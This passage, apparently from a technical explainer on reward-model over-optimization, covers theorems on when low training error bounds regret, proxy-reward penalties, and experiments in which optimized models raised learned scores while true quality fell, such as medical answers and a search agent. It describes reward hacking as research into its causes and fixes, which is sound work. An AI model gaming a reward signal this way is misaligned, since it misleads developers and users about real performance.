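A missed interaction isn't always harmful. If the coefficient were +1.8 instead of −1.8, the additive fit would have the same average error, but (1, 1) really would be the best option. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simpler case, in which a reward model adds the same constant to every reward. All its estimates are wrong, but it still always selects the right option. The harm depends on whether the errors favour the options that optimization selects.

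### What low training error guarantees

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues (2025) study when a low average error on the training data guarantees low regret. They scale regret so that the best possible behaviour has regret 0 and the worst has regret 1. They call a data distribution "safe" if regret stays below L after optimizing any reward model whose average error on that distribution is at most ε, measured as a fraction of the range of rewards.

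Their positive result is that if every option has some chance of appearing in the data, a small enough ε makes the distribution safe. For one prompt and a single choice of response, it is enough that

ε < (probability of the rarest response)·L/√2,

and this condition is within a factor of √2 of the best possible. But if the rarest response makes up a millionth of the data and L is 0.1, the average error has to be below 0.00000007 of the reward range.

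If the allowed average error ε is fixed in advance, there may be no data distribution that rules out bad behaviour. Suppose some bad behaviour has a regret of at least L and uses only options that make up less than ε of the data. A reward model can overrate those options, be right about everything else, and still have an average error below ε. Fluri and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that answers harmful questions in a rare style, with a cat emoji in place of every space. If there are at least 1/ε bad behaviours with no options in common (for example, a hundred such styles when ε = 1%), at least one must be rare, so no data distribution is safe.

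In the drug example, the average absolute error is less than 3% of the reward range, but the regret is 0.8. The positive result doesn't help here, because an additive model can't bring its error close to zero.

Developers usually regularize by adding a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, typically the language model before reinforcement learning. Fluri and colleagues prove that the optimized policy does better than the reference policy if the data cover every option, the error is small enough, and the reference isn't already optimal once the penalty is included. However, for any fixed ε and penalty, a data distribution is still unsafe if the options used by the worst behaviour are rare enough. The penalty helps because those options have to be rarer than they would without it.

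The same holds for the standard method with the Bradley-Terry model and a penalty on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference policy. It is enough that every prompt has some bad response that is sufficiently unlikely under the reference policy. Language models probably meet this condition, since they give almost all possible responses a tiny probability.

These theorems are about the worst reward model that passes the error test, and Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that real training may not produce it. A correct low-order assumption would also rule out many of the worst cases, such as a reward model that overrates one rare combination of 20 features and is right about all the others. But if the assumption is wrong, it can create errors at rare combinations, as it did for the two drugs.

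Restricting the system's behaviour helps in theory too. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates a 2022 theorem by Joar Skalse and others about systems that can vary their behaviour continuously. For such a system, some change in behaviour raises either the approximate reward or the true reward and lowers the other, unless the approximate reward is constant or ranks all behaviours exactly as the true reward does. If the system is limited to a finite set of behaviours, some approximate rewards avoid this problem under mild conditions.

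Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give a bound that depends on how far behaviour has moved. Let ρ be the correlation between estimated and true rewards under the reference policy. Measured in standard deviations, the true reward improves by at least

(1/ρ)·(improvement in estimated reward − √((1 − ρ²)·χ²)).

The chi-squared divergence χ² is large when the new policy often chooses options that the reference policy rarely chose. In the drug example, where ρ is 0.95, choosing at random from the 10% of training options with the highest estimates gives χ² = 9 and a guaranteed improvement of 0.8 standard deviations. For the top 1%, χ² is 99 and the bound guarantees no improvement, although the true improvement would be 1.3 standard deviations. For a policy that chooses (1, 1), which never appears in the data, χ² is infinite.

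Laidlaw and colleagues therefore recommend penalizing the χ² divergence instead of the KL divergence. In their language-model test, a larger reward model supplied the "true" reward. The reference policy scored 16.4, and optimizing without a penalty lowered the score to 9.2. The best KL penalty gave 16.8 and the best χ² penalty gave 16.9, so having a penalty mattered much more than which one they used.

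### Over-optimization in experiments

In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton showed that as optimization against a reward model continues, the true reward first rises and then falls. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study how far one can go with n comparisons. In their theoretical model, responses have independent, normally distributed rewards with a standard deviation of one, and each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. If the optimized policy has a KL divergence of D from the reference policy, the gain in true reward is at most

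√(2·min{D, log(1 + 2pn)}).

With p = 1, the data limit the gain to 3.9 with a thousand comparisons and 5.4 with a million. Once D exceeds about log(pn), optimizing further can't raise this limit and risks exploiting errors.

In a test of the theory, reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters were trained on up to 300,000 choices made by a 70-billion-parameter model. The best achievable gain grew roughly as √(log n), though log n fitted almost as well. The theory also assumes that a comparison gives no information about responses outside it. Low-order structure saves data because comparisons do give information about other responses, so the bound doesn't apply to a learner that exploits this structure.

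Unlike these experiments, the medical study in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* at least partly identifies what the reward model got wrong, because grouping the criteria reduced the damage. In a repeat of the training, the weighted sum reduced appropriateness from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 steps, and to 23.8 by the end. With a reward based on groups of criteria, which also withheld a group's credit for specific failures, appropriateness was 50.3 after 50 steps and 35.3 at the end.

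The usual score, coverage of the criteria, did not show this decline. Two AI judges that saw the medical answers without any criteria preferred the untrained model 66% and 94% of the time. The training material doesn't seem to be the cause, since training the model to imitate example answers from the same dataset raised appropriateness to 66.3.

Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, reports a similar failure in a language model trained to search for information. A weighted sum of several reward components kept rising for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. To fix this, Verma made the reward depend on whether the answer was correct, which adds an interaction between correctness and the other components. This is one practitioner's account, so it is weaker evidence than the controlled medical comparison.

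### Finding the missing interaction

Testing on held-out data can reveal an interaction, but ordinary data may contain little information about it. In the drug example, adding the interaction to the model would improve the held-out log-likelihood by only about 0.00035 per choice. Comparing more extreme doses makes the interaction much easier to find. The table gives the number of choices needed for an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level, if people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model.

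| Comparisons | Choices needed |
|---|---|
| Random pairs from the original data | 11,000 |
| x1 = 0.5 against x1 = 0, half with x2 = 0 and half with x2 = 0.5 | 640 |
| x1 = 1 against x1 = 0, half with x2 = 0 and half with x2 = 1 | 50 |

With 20 features, testing all 190 pairs in the last way would take about 9,500 choices, and around ten pairs would appear to interact by chance. The tests would also miss interactions that appear only when a third feature changes. Somebody also has to produce the unusual options, and some may be impossible or, as with drugs, dangerous to try.

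Checking the options that the optimized system chooses takes less data. The additive model predicts that 70% of people will prefer (1, 1) to an ordinary option with both doses at 0.25, but only 45% would. About 30 choices are usually enough to expose this error, while a test that averages over all options could easily miss it. *CriticHack* (2026) found this problem in a reward model for robots, where the overall evaluation hid errors on the cases that optimization made more common.

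A developer can then collect new choices between the system's outputs and retrain the reward model. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), repeated retraining slows over-optimization, but each round helps less than the last. If the cause is a missing interaction, the developer also has to add it to the model, since an additive model would choose (1, 1) even if trained on data from the full range of doses.

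### Staying near the data and reporting uncertainty

If the developer can't find the interaction, keeping the system near the data limits the damage. In the example, a dose limit of 0.5 ensures a true reward of 0.55, but it also rules out (1, 0), which has a reward of 1. *PIRA* (2025) notes that such limits often prevent a model from performing as well as it could. In the medical study, a KL penalty strong enough to restore appropriateness also kept the model from learning much, so its coverage stayed close to that of the untrained model.

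*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) proposes reducing the reward where uncertainty is high. But the usual standard error is calculated as if the model had the right structure, so it can be small even when the estimate is far off. With a million scores and unit noise, the additive model would estimate the reward of (1, 1) as 1.21 with a standard error of 0.007, when the true value is 0.2. Training several additive models and checking whether they agree wouldn't help, because they would all have the same error.

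If the model included the product x1·x2, then with only 10,000 scores its standard error at (1, 1) would be 0.28, and it would correctly rank (1, 0) above (1, 1) more than 98% of the time. This works because the modeller knows the interaction is a product. If it could be any smooth function, data from doses below 0.5 would provide little information about what happens at 1.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) looks for the policy with the best worst-case reward over all reward functions that correlate sufficiently with the estimate. Considering all of them can make the policy too cautious, so one version considers only weighted sums of known features. If the true reward depends on the product of x1 and x2, but the known features include only x1 and x2 themselves, the true reward isn't among the functions considered and the worst-case guarantee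 doesn't cover it.
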